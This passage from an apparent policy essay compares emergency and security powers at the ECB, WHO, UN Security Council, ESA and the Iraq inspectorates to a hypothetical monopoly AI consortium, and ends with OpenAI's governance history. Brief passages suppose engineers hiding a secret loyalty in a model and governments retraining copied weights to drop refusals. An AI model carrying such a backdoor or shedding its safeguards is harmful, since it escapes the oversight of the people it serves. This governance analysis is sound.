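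### What Congress could do

The US Federal Reserve faced similar choices in 2008. In March it lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In September it let another, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, saying the law did not allow it to lend without adequate security. A day later it agreed to the AIG loan, and the government took almost 80% of the company in return. Here too, refusing to lend shaped events at least as much as lending did, since Lehman's failure turned the banks' existing troubles into a worldwide panic.

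The 2010 law that ended the Federal Reserve's rescues of individual firms also barred emergency loans to insolvent borrowers and required prompt reports to Congress. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, it set up new lending programmes within these limits. That December, Congress closed several of them and reclaimed most of the money it had set aside to cover losses.

The ECB's powers have not been cut back as the Federal Reserve's have, probably for constitutional more than cultural reasons. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers with an ordinary law. To change the ECB's mandate, all 27 EU states must ratify a treaty amendment, and the countries that benefit from its bond purchases have no reason to agree to a narrower mandate. The ratification requirement was meant to keep the mandate small, but it now protects the powers the ECB has added by interpretation.

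### Where the analogy breaks

The ECB always remained subject to the law. It defended itself in court, published the Irish letters after the EU's ombudsman pressed it to reconsider, and responded to the German judges' objections while insisting that only the EU court could judge it. It had to do this because euros work only as long as courts, banks and tax offices treat them as money. The ECB also relies on national central banks to carry out most of its operations, so a German court could threaten to withdraw the largest of those banks. A consortium that trained and ran its models in its own data centres would depend on its members for electricity, chips and territory, but perhaps for nothing else.

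Money creation also has a natural limit. New euros buy only what people are willing to sell, and each euro is eventually worth less as the ECB creates more. A lead in AI might instead grow with use if the models help build their successors.

A central bank cannot overpower armies by creating money. The Greek government thought the cost of leaving the euro was too high, but the ECB could not have stopped it from leaving, printing its own currency and defaulting. The ECB's record therefore shows how far a sole supplier can push governments that are still free to leave if they accept the economic damage. A consortium with a decisive capability might not leave governments that freedom, and we cannot learn from any central bank's history how such a consortium would behave.

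## The World Health Organization and the UN Security Council in emergencies

The European Central Bank took on its crisis powers openly and within months. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes the same pattern at the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Security Council. In emergencies, both used powers that nobody had clearly given them. Some of those powers became permanent, while courts and critics forced the organisations to scale back others. The differences between these cases are the best available evidence on what would happen to powers that an AI consortium gained in a disaster.

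### Why a leap is not just fast creep

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an organisation acts openly in a crisis. Theories of mission creep describe this poorly because they usually assume that staff evade members' oversight. In an authority leap, the organisation takes over tasks that belonged to other bodies and overrides rights of the states or people under its authority. It needs at least the tacit consent of its strongest members, who could otherwise cut its funding or ignore it.

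The conflict is then between those who hold the new power, including strong states, and those subject to it. Closer supervision by the members is a sensible remedy for creep, but it does little to prevent a leap that the leading members want, as the United States might want one under MacAskill's draft treaty.

In his article, Kreuder-Sonnen expects ratchets to be more common than rollbacks because the strong states that benefit from a new power can usually block its repeal, each use serves as a precedent for the next, and courts are reluctant to overrule anyone during a crisis. In his book, which he summarises in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), he puts more weight on argument, and says the outcome depends on which side can persuade a wider audience that the powers are, or are not, proportionate. Defenders do well if people still feel threatened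 and the measures seem to have worked, while critics do well if the danger has faded or the measures violate rights that almost everybody accepts.

He picked cases in which a leap had already happened, so we cannot use them to estimate how often crises produce one. Some crises weaken international organisations instead. He and the political theorist Jonathan White give the first months of Covid as an example in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a collection of short essays on his theory.

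### Travel advice without a mandate

Before 2003 the WHO could do little about an outbreak that a government wanted to hide. Its regulations covered a short list of diseases, such as cholera and plague, and its staff could publish only what the affected state had approved. In November 2002 an unknown pneumonia, later named SARS, appeared in China. It infected 8,096 people around the world and killed 774.

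From April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong, and later to other places, including Toronto. It did this without asking the governments concerned, and it publicly criticised China for its handling of the SARS outbreak. No rule clearly allowed either step. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, find an implicit basis for them in the WHO's constitution, which makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work. But under the same constitution, the WHO gives emergency aid at the request of governments or with their acceptance, and it is doubtful that China accepted.

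The WHO's advice was effective even though it was not binding. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that governments protested in public while hurrying to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. Because travellers followed the advice, the WHO did not need to give their governments orders.

The WHO had been trying to modernise its regulations since the mid-1990s, but the talks had stalled, partly because nobody could define in advance an emergency caused by an unknown disease. SARS ended the deadlock. The outbreak was over within months, and WHO officials could present the measures they had taken without authorisation as the model for the new rules. Under the 2005 regulations, the director-general decides whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern", even if the affected country objects, and can then issue recommendations.

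Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, notes that the new regulations direct the WHO's recommendations to governments, not to the public, and sees this as a modest attempt by member states to take back some of the power the WHO had used. The recommendations also lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

### The backlash over swine flu

The WHO first used its new powers on 25 April 2009, after a new strain of influenza had killed dozens of people in Mexico. The director-general, Margaret Chan, took advice from a committee whose membership the WHO kept secret. In early May the WHO stopped listing enormous numbers of deaths and illness on its website as a criterion for a pandemic. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, although this flu was no more severe than seasonal flu.

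The declaration cost governments a great deal of money. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic occurred, and the WHO's alert directly triggered eleven of those contracts. Many of the doses went unused. When the WHO finally published the committee's names in August 2010, many of its members turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited.

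The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, held a public inquiry and severely criticised the WHO. The WHO's own review found no direct evidence that industry had influenced its decisions, but it faulted the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. Member states endorsed that review. In 2013, new guidance encouraged governments to act on their own risk assessments instead of the WHO's global alert level. Kreuder-Sonnen counts this as a rollback. It fits his theory well because the danger had turned out to be mild and the measures expensive.

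Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also describe an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier and more tempting for an organisation to declare the next emergency. The flu case supports this, but the next crisis, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, does not. The WHO waited until August to declare an emergency, and critics complained that it had done too little.

Heath offers one explanation for both failures. Whether a situation justifies extraordinary powers is partly a political question, but the WHO leaves it to medical experts, whose answer is then easy to attack as bad science or bad politics. An AI consortium would have the same problem if its engineers had to decide when a cyberattack had become an emergency.

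### After Covid

Covid showed how little the WHO can do when strong states ignore its advice. It declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel, but many governments restricted travel anyway. The main legal result was a set of amendments to the 2005 regulations. The United States proposed the first large package in January 2022, and member states adopted a much-reduced version by consensus in June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and create a committee of member states to oversee them, but they do not let the WHO punish anybody.

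By then American policy had reversed. The United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025 (ASCP, *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness*, 2025) and left the WHO in January 2026. South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, calls rejecting the amendments misguided. Seven of the eleven rejecting states said they first needed their parliaments' approval. Some did reject the amendments mainly to protect their sovereignty, which South Centre gives as the main motive of the countries other than the United States.

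The American exit left the WHO's powers over its remaining members unchanged. The United States could manage without the WHO because it has its own disease-control agency and drug industry. Members of a monopoly AI consortium would have no such substitute if they left.

### Laws for every country

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can give orders that bind every member state if it finds a threat to peace. Before September 2001, it had used this power for particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. The resolution ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten their borders, and it set no end date. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty that most states had not ratified, so the Council imposed rules on those states that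 they had been free to refuse.

Colombia had a seat on the Council, and its deputy ambassador later explained the silence by asking, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" American officials wrote most of the resolution, and the United States needed no new laws to comply with it. The resolution did the most harm to people in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new laws to suppress their opponents.

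In 2004 the Council legislated again with Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected that the Charter does not make the Council a legislature, but they won only minor changes to the text. When the Council passed a third such law in 2014, on people travelling abroad to fight for terrorist groups, hardly any government objected.

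Kreuder-Sonnen explains this ratchet by the lasting fear of terrorism and by the fact that the laws seemed to intrude only on states' sovereignty, which moves the public less than harm to individuals. Monika Heupel (in Heupel and colleagues) adds that the Council also made Resolution 1540 feel routine. Its committee worked with respected agencies, asked for the kind of reports that governments already wrote for other UN bodies, offered help with compliance and did not punish states that ignored it. It also gave places on its expert group to academics, some of whom had criticised the resolution. A consortium could win over doubtful governments in much the same way, by offering free security audits and training.

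Heupel also warns against exaggerating the change. Apart from follow-ups, the Council had passed only three such laws in twenty years, so governments seem to have accepted the practice for terrorism but not as a general power.

### The blacklists and the courts

The Council had less success in keeping its power to impose sanctions on individuals. It had a list of people it suspected of links to al-Qaeda, and after September 2001 it added many more names. Every state had to freeze the money of anyone on the list and stop them from travelling. People on the list had no right to see the evidence against them or to appeal to a court.

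Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the Security Council put on its sanctions list in October 2001, sued in the EU's courts because an EU regulation had frozen his assets in Europe. In September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him. The judges held that they could not review the Security Council's decision but could review the EU regulation, and that the EU had denied Kadi a hearing.

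The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. In 2011 it strengthened the office. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it now comes off after 60 days unless all members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The Council removed Kadi in 2012. People on most of its other sanctions lists still have no ombudsperson.

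The permanent members mostly wanted to keep both the laws and the unchecked blacklist, so their power cannot explain why only the blacklist changed. Kreuder-Sonnen credits the critics' better arguments. The blacklist harmed named individuals, whose treatment a Canadian court compared to Kafka's *The Trial*, and the public was less frightened by 2006 to 2012, when the dispute was greatest.

That is probably right, but it understates how much the critics' influence depended on their position. The Council has no banks of its own, so it could freeze Kadi's money in Europe only through the EU, whose judges could refuse to cooperate. A consortium that carried out emergency measures with its own systems would not give a court that chance to refuse.

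### An AI catastrophe, day by day

On 30 November 2026, Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that forced services offline the week before. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's cyber security agency has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

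Dealing with the attack on the ministry did not require a consortium, and "assisted" may mean only that the attackers used an AI tool for part of the work. A worse case can be inferred. Suppose a monopoly consortium exists, and somebody releases a program that uses a stolen AI model to find a new way into each network it reaches, so fixing one network does not protect the next. Benefit payments stop in several countries, then hospital records and electricity control systems fail. Only the consortium has models that can find and repair the weaknesses as fast as the program exploits them, partly because its charter has kept everyone else from building such models.

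On the first day, governments ask the consortium for help, and it asks for traffic records from telephone and internet companies to see where the program is spreading. These records contain a good deal of information about private citizens. By the second day, ministries and power companies give the consortium's model direct control of their systems, because telling thousands of administrators what to repair takes too long.

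On the third day, the consortium asks cloud companies to shut down machines that appear to be running the stolen model, and software companies to send the consortium's fixes to all their customers without the usual testing. By the end of the week, one government has refused access, and the country's networks keep reinfecting those of its neighbours. The consortium advises telephone companies elsewhere to cut their links to that country. Like the WHO's travel advice, this advice is not binding, but most companies follow it.

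An engineered virus would lead to similar requests over weeks instead of days. The consortium's models might design a vaccine, which would require patient records and genetic sequences. Investigators would want the order records of companies that make DNA, to find out who built the virus. Since the first doses would be scarce, someone would have to tell factories what to produce and decide which countries got doses first. The WHO could declare the emergency under its regulations, but governments would take their requests to the consortium because it would have the vaccine.

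The strongest members would consent to all of this because their own citizens would be in danger. Kreuder-Sonnen's condition for an authority leap would be easy to meet, and each request would be reasonable.

### Which powers would be hard to hand back

| Power | How it could end | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to cut off a country | The attack stops | Little; the WHO lifted its SARS travel advice within about three months |
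| Deciding who gets vaccine first | Factories catch up with demand | Long contracts between the consortium and suppliers |
| Citizens' data | The consortium deletes the records | Copies, and models that the consortium has trained on the data |
| Control of networks | Owners cancel the consortium's access | Owners who cannot maintain the repaired systems or check what else has changed |
| Watching data centres and DNA orders | Governments declare the danger over | The stolen model and the virus's design still exist |

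The last two powers are the most likely to become permanent. SARS had a clear end, but terrorism did not, and the danger from a stolen model would be more like terrorism because copies could remain in circulation. The powers would also apply mainly to companies and governments, as Resolution 1373 did, so few individuals would have an obvious grievance.

The data should be easier to recover, because privacy is the kind of right that helped Kadi. But Kadi knew that his accounts were frozen, whereas a person whose telephone records had helped to train a defensive model would probably never find out, and so could not bring a case.

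The consortium would also be the main source of information on whether the danger had passed. If its engineers reported, perhaps correctly, that the program was still hidden in the power grid, no minister would want to be responsible for cutting off their access.

### Do rules agreed in advance help?

The usual reply is that governments should write the emergency rules beforehand, with limits and end dates. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest letting one body decide whether an emergency exists and another act on that decision, with a review afterwards. In an AI consortium, a council of members might declare the emergency and vote on renewing it, while the engineers could do only what the declaration allowed.

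Sceptics answer that nobody can foresee a crisis well enough to write useful rules, so lawmakers choose vague wording under which almost any measure counts as "necessary" once a crisis comes. Heath accepts much of this but thinks it applies less to procedure. Lawmakers can specify who decides, whom they must consult and what they must publish without predicting the disaster. Officials may still break these rules, but everyone will be able to see the breach.

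In the essays by Heupel and colleagues, the political theorist Markus Patberg doubts that courts would enforce such rules during a crisis, since judges fear obstructing the rescue and know less than the officials they are judging. He also points out that the EU's emergencies led to new institutions, which rules for temporary measures do not cover. Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that well-designed rules would have to guarantee effective court review and limit the building of permanent institutions, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out how.

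The best evidence that rules set in advance work comes from Germany. Astrid Séville, another contributor, wrote in April 2021 that the country's Covid restrictions had stayed within a law on infectious diseases and that courts had sometimes overturned them. By then, parliament also had to renew the main legal declaration behind the restrictions every three months. It let the declaration lapse in November 2021, though it kept some narrower measures. But Germany had strong courts and an opposition that wanted to win elections, which a treaty organisation lacks.

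End dates have been less effective at the international level. The WHO declared an emergency over the spread of polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations every few months in 2025. The Security Council set up the Resolution 1540 committee for no more than two years, but in 2022 it extended the committee's mandate to 2032. Both extensions may have been justified, but in each case the body using the powers granted the extension itself and needed no one else's approval.

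The 2011 rule for the blacklist is a better model, because it made removal the default and required the committee to agree to keep a name. A charter could likewise end emergency access to a country's networks after 90 days unless that country asked for more. A consortium much stronger than its members might not honour the expiry date, and even if it did, a country with no other defence would have to ask for more. The rule would be useful only if, between emergencies, the consortium had trained national teams and given them tools good enough to take over.

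## Military and intelligence use of the European Space Agency and the UN inspectors in Iraq

Member states can turn a shared technical body to security work without an emergency. Members of the European Space Agency (ESA), which develops Europe's joint rockets and satellites, did so openly by voting money for defence and interpreting an old clause in the agency's charter more broadly. In Iraq in the 1990s, US intelligence services secretly used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on a government the United States wanted removed. The members of an AI consortium could try either method, and a frontier model would be more useful to them than a satellite or an inspection team.

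### What "peaceful" means

Ten countries signed ESA's convention in 1975, and the agency now has 23 members. Article II commits them to cooperate in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes", but the convention does not define "peaceful". Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed for *Europe in Space*, explains that the word can mean non-military or, more broadly, non-aggressive, which allows defence. Klimburg-Witjes, of the University of Vienna, argues that this vagueness gives ESA a lot of room to support its members' armed forces. CERN's convention leaves much less room because it explicitly rules out military work.

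ESA told Parsonson that Article II forbids only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace, in line with the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It also said that international law does not prohibit technology with both civilian and military uses.

The argument from international law is weaker than the argument from practice. The Outer Space Treaty governs what states may do in space, and France may lawfully own a spy satellite, but that does not tell us whether ESA's founders wanted ESA to build one. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how the parties have applied it since signing. Madden says that for at least 20 years ESA has read the clause as allowing security and defence work, and that its members have voted for programmes with defence aspects.

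### Galileo and Copernicus

The best-known of these programmes belong to the EU, a separate organisation with different members. ESA develops the satellites, and the EU pays for most of the work and decides who may use the satellites.

Galileo is Europe's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signals, but it also broadcasts an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam or fake and is reserved for government-authorised users such as police forces, emergency services and armies. The Copernicus satellites monitor the land, sea and air, mostly for environmental purposes, and their data is free. One Copernicus service also supports border and maritime surveillance and EU missions abroad.

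Access to Galileo's encrypted signal depended on politics. In 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the EU, the European Commission began to exclude British companies from the secure parts of Galileo, which Britain had helped to pay for. That November the British government gave up on using Galileo for defence. Britain was still a full member of ESA, but ESA could not prevent the exclusion.

ESA could still describe itself as a civil agency because it only developed the technology and others used it. Similarly, a mandate limited to research and development might not keep an AI consortium out of military affairs. The consortium could adapt a model to a defence ministry's specifications, hand it over, and truthfully report that it had only done development.

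### From Ukraine to Bremen

Unlike Madden's account, Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) describes ESA as disavowing any connection to defence for its first 50 years and changing its position only in 2025. Both accounts are probably right, because ESA had long built systems that armies could use but had not run a defence programme of its own.

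The war in Ukraine made military use of ESA easier to propose. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, ESA broke off a joint Mars mission with Russia, and Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, an American company's satellite network. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted 500 to 43 for a resolution on the EU's space-based defence capabilities (*Strategic Compass and EU space-based defence capabilities*, 2023). In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and European governments began to ask what would happen if it did the same to them.

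In June 2025, after a speech by the EU's commissioner for defence and space, ESA's council passed a resolution that allowed staff to prepare a security programme (ESA, 2025). In October, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said the agency's convention did not need to change because members had discussed the matter at length and now read "peaceful purposes" to include defence. He said the best proof was that "they asked me to table a programme". The news report that quotes him, *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, republished by the campaign group Space4Peace, notes that defence was once a "forbidden" topic at ESA.

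Ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 and approved a record €22.3 billion for the European Space Agency over three years. The new programme, European Resilience from Space, would start with frequent, detailed satellite images, supported by navigation and secure communications. ESA (2025) announced a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change.

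Breaking Defense reported that ministers had approved €1.35 billion, but Payload, a space news site, reported that ESA had secured €1.2 billion of the €1.35 billion it sought and hoped to raise at least another €250 million from defence ministries. ESA left the programme open to further contributions for a year, which it does not normally do. On either figure, defence takes only about a twentieth of the budget. But it was popular with governments, which pledged €166.63 million for one Earth observation element that needed €100 million, according to Parsonson, while the human and robotic exploration programme got a little over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had projected.

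The work has gone ahead in 2026, though Article II has not changed since 1975. In January ESA announced that it had appointed the head of a new directorate whose job includes supporting its members' defence priorities. In June European officials approved the performance requirements for a satellite imaging system for security (Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*). On 17 September ESA (2026) gave the companies ICEYE and Leonardo contracts to design competing versions of it. The Commission is paying for the studies and sets the security requirements, and it plans to start running the service for security and defence users in 2028.

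### Who could have objected

Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are neutral, so they were the members most likely to resist, but if any of them did, it was in private. Aschbacher said that all 23 members agreed to include defence projects, and neither Parsonson nor Breaking Defense names a country that opposed them. Switzerland's government said after Bremen that it supports a "resilient" European space sector (SERI, the Swiss research ministry's agency). *Even in Space* (diplo.news, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Austrian and Swiss defence ministers were working more closely with Germany and Luxembourg on space and other matters.

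ESA's rules also made objecting less useful. Every member has to pay for the science programme and common costs in proportion to its national income, but nearly everything else, including the defence programme, is optional. A majority of members can accept an optional programme, and a country that objects can declare itself uninterested and pay nothing towards it. Amending the convention requires the consent of every member. A government that wanted ESA to stay civilian could therefore have vetoed an attempt to delete the phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes", but it had little hope of stopping the other members once they agreed to reinterpret the phrase.

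It is hard to call this an abuse. The members made the decision openly, Europe faces a real enemy, and governments can stop paying at the next budget round. ESA also has no monopoly, since European countries have kept many space capabilities in their own national agencies, as the Aerospace Corporation (2026), an American research organisation, points out. A neutral state that stays out of the defence programme loses little. But the clause that seemed to limit the agency only reflected what its members were willing to do together, and the limit shifted when their willingness changed.

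### Inspectors on loan

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a narrower job than ESA and a more hostile host government. The Security Council created it after the Gulf War of 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. *Report of the First Panel* (Amorim, 1999), a review for the Security Council chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, credits UNSCOM with destroying more than 88,000 chemical munitions and discovering a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995.

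UNSCOM owned little and employed few people. It relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and went on paying (United Nations, 2000). Governments also lent equipment, and the United States supplied photographs from U-2 spy planes. Borrowing was cheap and quick, and it was probably the only way to assemble such a team in 1991, since most people who knew how to build missiles or nerve gas worked for a government.

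Iraq kept moving its weapons and documents to hide them from the inspectors, so UNSCOM decided to listen to the people moving them. The fullest account is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners that inspectors could carry. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the missions in 1996, and analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States decoded the recordings.

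The security forces who hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about his security. Ekeus told members of the Security Council about this early in 1997. Lynch (1999) reports in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that Ritter later said his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety, and that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to pass their findings to their governments.

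Those safeguards depended on UNSCOM running the operation, which it stopped doing in March 1998. The United States replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to its National Security Agency. American officials said carrying scanners had become too dangerous for the inspectors. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out so that it could control everything.

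From then on, only UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy were allowed to see the results. The Israelis had supplied full transcripts, but the National Security Agency returned partial ones. American officials said they had passed on everything relevant to the weapons search and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam. UNSCOM had no way of checking this, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans at one point let them visit the agency's headquarters to look at the raw material.

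### What officials admitted

The story came out in January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days. The bombing had targeted several organisations that UNSCOM had been watching, such as the Special Security Organization, though Lynch could not establish whether the intercepts had been used to help choose the targets.

Until then, American officials had denied using such intelligence for American purposes. Now they acknowledged receiving it but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. The State Department's spokesman said that, as far as he knew, no American had ever gathered information with UNSCOM's staff to bring down Saddam's government. Lippman and Goshko (1999) noted in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this wording leaves open the possibility that an operation with a proper purpose had produced information useful for another one. Butler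 flatly denied spying: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not."

A second and more serious allegation followed on 2 March in the Washington Post, whose report Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996 UNSCOM set up a radio link to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The American technicians who installed the equipment hid antennas in it to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. At least two other technicians who ran the cameras worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

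The White House would not comment directly on the hidden antennas, and the evidence for them comes from anonymous officials and documents that the newspaper had seen. Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied knowing about such an operation. Ritter made larger claims in a book, including that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996, but he did not offer proof of all of them. The first operation is well established, and the second probably took place but was never officially confirmed.

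The scandal made it very hard to send UNSCOM back to Iraq, though it had not ended the inspections. Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left just before the bombing. RFE/RL reported that Russia and China wanted Butler replaced and that France wanted an inspection system without officials on loan from governments. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations (1999)).

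### UNMOVIC's own staff

Amorim's panel had recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible. It also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors, and wanted no one to use inspections for anything beyond what the Security Council had asked for.

UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, turned this into rules in April 2000. The UN would pay the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC would accept unpaid experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence from governments. The head of that office would decide what was useful and share sensitive material only with people Blix named. According to *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000), the Council accepted the plan fairly smoothly, although Russia reserved its position on how UNMOVIC would work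 in practice. UNMOVIC also had its own funding, from a small share of Iraq's oil exports.

Iraq did not admit the inspectors until November 2002. They found no evidence that it had revived its weapons programmes, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. An American search afterwards found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's rules seem to have worked, in that it reached its own conclusions under heavy pressure from the United States, the UN's strongest member, but they did not oblige the United States to accept those conclusions.

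The reform also left UNMOVIC dependent on governments for tips, and a government can mislead inspectors by choosing which tips to pass on. Employing the staff directly settles whom they answer to, but governments still have more information than they do.

### A pooled AI body

ESA and the Iraq inspections suggest how members might use an AI consortium for security work, though this is inference. The easiest route would be an optional programme. If most members wanted a version of the consortium's model that finds weaknesses in computer networks, for "non-aggressive" purposes, they could offer to pay for it, and members who objected could stay out, as a neutral state can at ESA. But the objectors would already have paid for most of it, because the compulsory programme would be the general model itself, and adapting a model costs far less than training one. This is less of a problem at ESA,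 where the compulsory programme is science, and a telescope is of little use to an army.

The broad reading of "peaceful" would also exclude less for an AI consortium than for a space agency. A satellite picture can guide an evacuation or a missile, but an attacker still needs the missile. Finding a flaw in a power company's software is much of the work of attacking it, and a model that finds one has done that work whether the person asking wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

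Seconded staff would be hard to avoid. Few people can train frontier models, and they earn more at companies than any treaty organisation would pay, so governments and firms would probably offer to lend them. An engineer who expects to return to a defence ministry has a reason to please it. The American technicians in Baghdad hid antennas in a camera system, and an engineer with access to training could try to hide a secret loyalty in a model, which would be harder to find. UNMOVIC's staffing rules could be copied into a charter almost word for word if members are willing to pay the salaries.

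Members might also want privileged queries, meaning the right to ask the model questions it refuses to answer for others, or to ask without leaving a record. Intelligence agencies would have a good case for secrecy, since their questions reveal what they know and fear. But whoever runs the servers could read every other government's questions and describe this as a by-product of maintenance. MacAskill's draft treaty would place half of the computing power outside the United States, which would prevent one country from hosting everything but give several countries the chance to read the queries.

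Giving members their own copies of the weights would be like the American takeover of the scanners in March 1998. Until then, UNSCOM could set the rules because its own people did the listening. After that, it received only what the United States chose to send. A government with its own copy of a model could retrain it to drop its refusals, and the consortium would have no record of how anyone used it. Splitting the weights among the founders, as MacAskill suggests, would prevent this while the parts stay separate, but somebody normally has to combine them to run the model.

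### Would distrustful members block military use?

A natural reply is that the members would police one another, since a government that fears its neighbours will not help pay for a weapon they might use. On this view, more distrust among the members would make the consortium safer.

The argument that distrust among members prevents military use fits ESA reasonably well. ESA's members kept defence off the agenda for most of its history, when they disagreed about how much a European agency should do for armies. They let it in when most of them came to fear Russia more than they distrusted each other. So distrust may well block an open military programme, but only as long as it lasts. MacAskill's nine founders are all military allies of the United States, which makes them more like ESA's members than the Security Council's, and a common enemy could persuade them to accept a defence programme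 just as quickly.

UNSCOM supports the argument much less well. The Security Council that oversaw it included Russia and China as well as the United States, so its members distrusted one another. Their distrust did not prevent anything, because the Council never voted on the hidden antennas and only a few officials handled the change of control over the intercepts. Even what Ekeus told Council members in 1997 does not seem to have stopped the listening. Distrust had an effect only after newspapers published the story. It then led to a better-designed inspectorate, but Iraq went almost four years without any inspectors.

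A consortium that included China could find it harder to run a military programme openly, while each side would have more reason to run one in secret. Its members would need their own inspectors, drawn from more than one side, who could examine the servers, staff contracts and training records at any time. They would also have less recourse against spying than the Security Council had over Iraq, where it could close UNSCOM and found another inspectorate. A government that discovered another member reading its queries could protest, but if the consortium had a monopoly, that government would have to keep using the same model or do without frontier AI.

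## OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government

Frontier AI companies have written most of their own limits. OpenAI and Anthropic set out theirs in charters, usage policies and contracts. Since 2023, investors, staff, customers and the US government have pushed against those limits. Neither company has a monopoly or is governed by a treaty, but unlike CERN, Intelsat and ESA, both have the kind of technology that an AI consortium would have.

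### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders thought a public charity would best serve their mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders to demand a profit. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's official filings. In 2016, OpenAI called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. The 2018 filing dropped the promise of openness, and the words about financial return were gone by the 2024 filing.

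OpenAI went further in its Charter of April 2018, published two years before it had a commercial product. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must put humanity's interests first, and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

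Training larger models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, could dismiss the chief executive, and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors.

### Five days in November 2023

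The board used that legal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors may have been wrong about Altman. They gave the public few reasons for firing him, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required dismissal. Either way, they could control OpenAI only with the consent of its engineers and of Microsoft, which supplied its computers.

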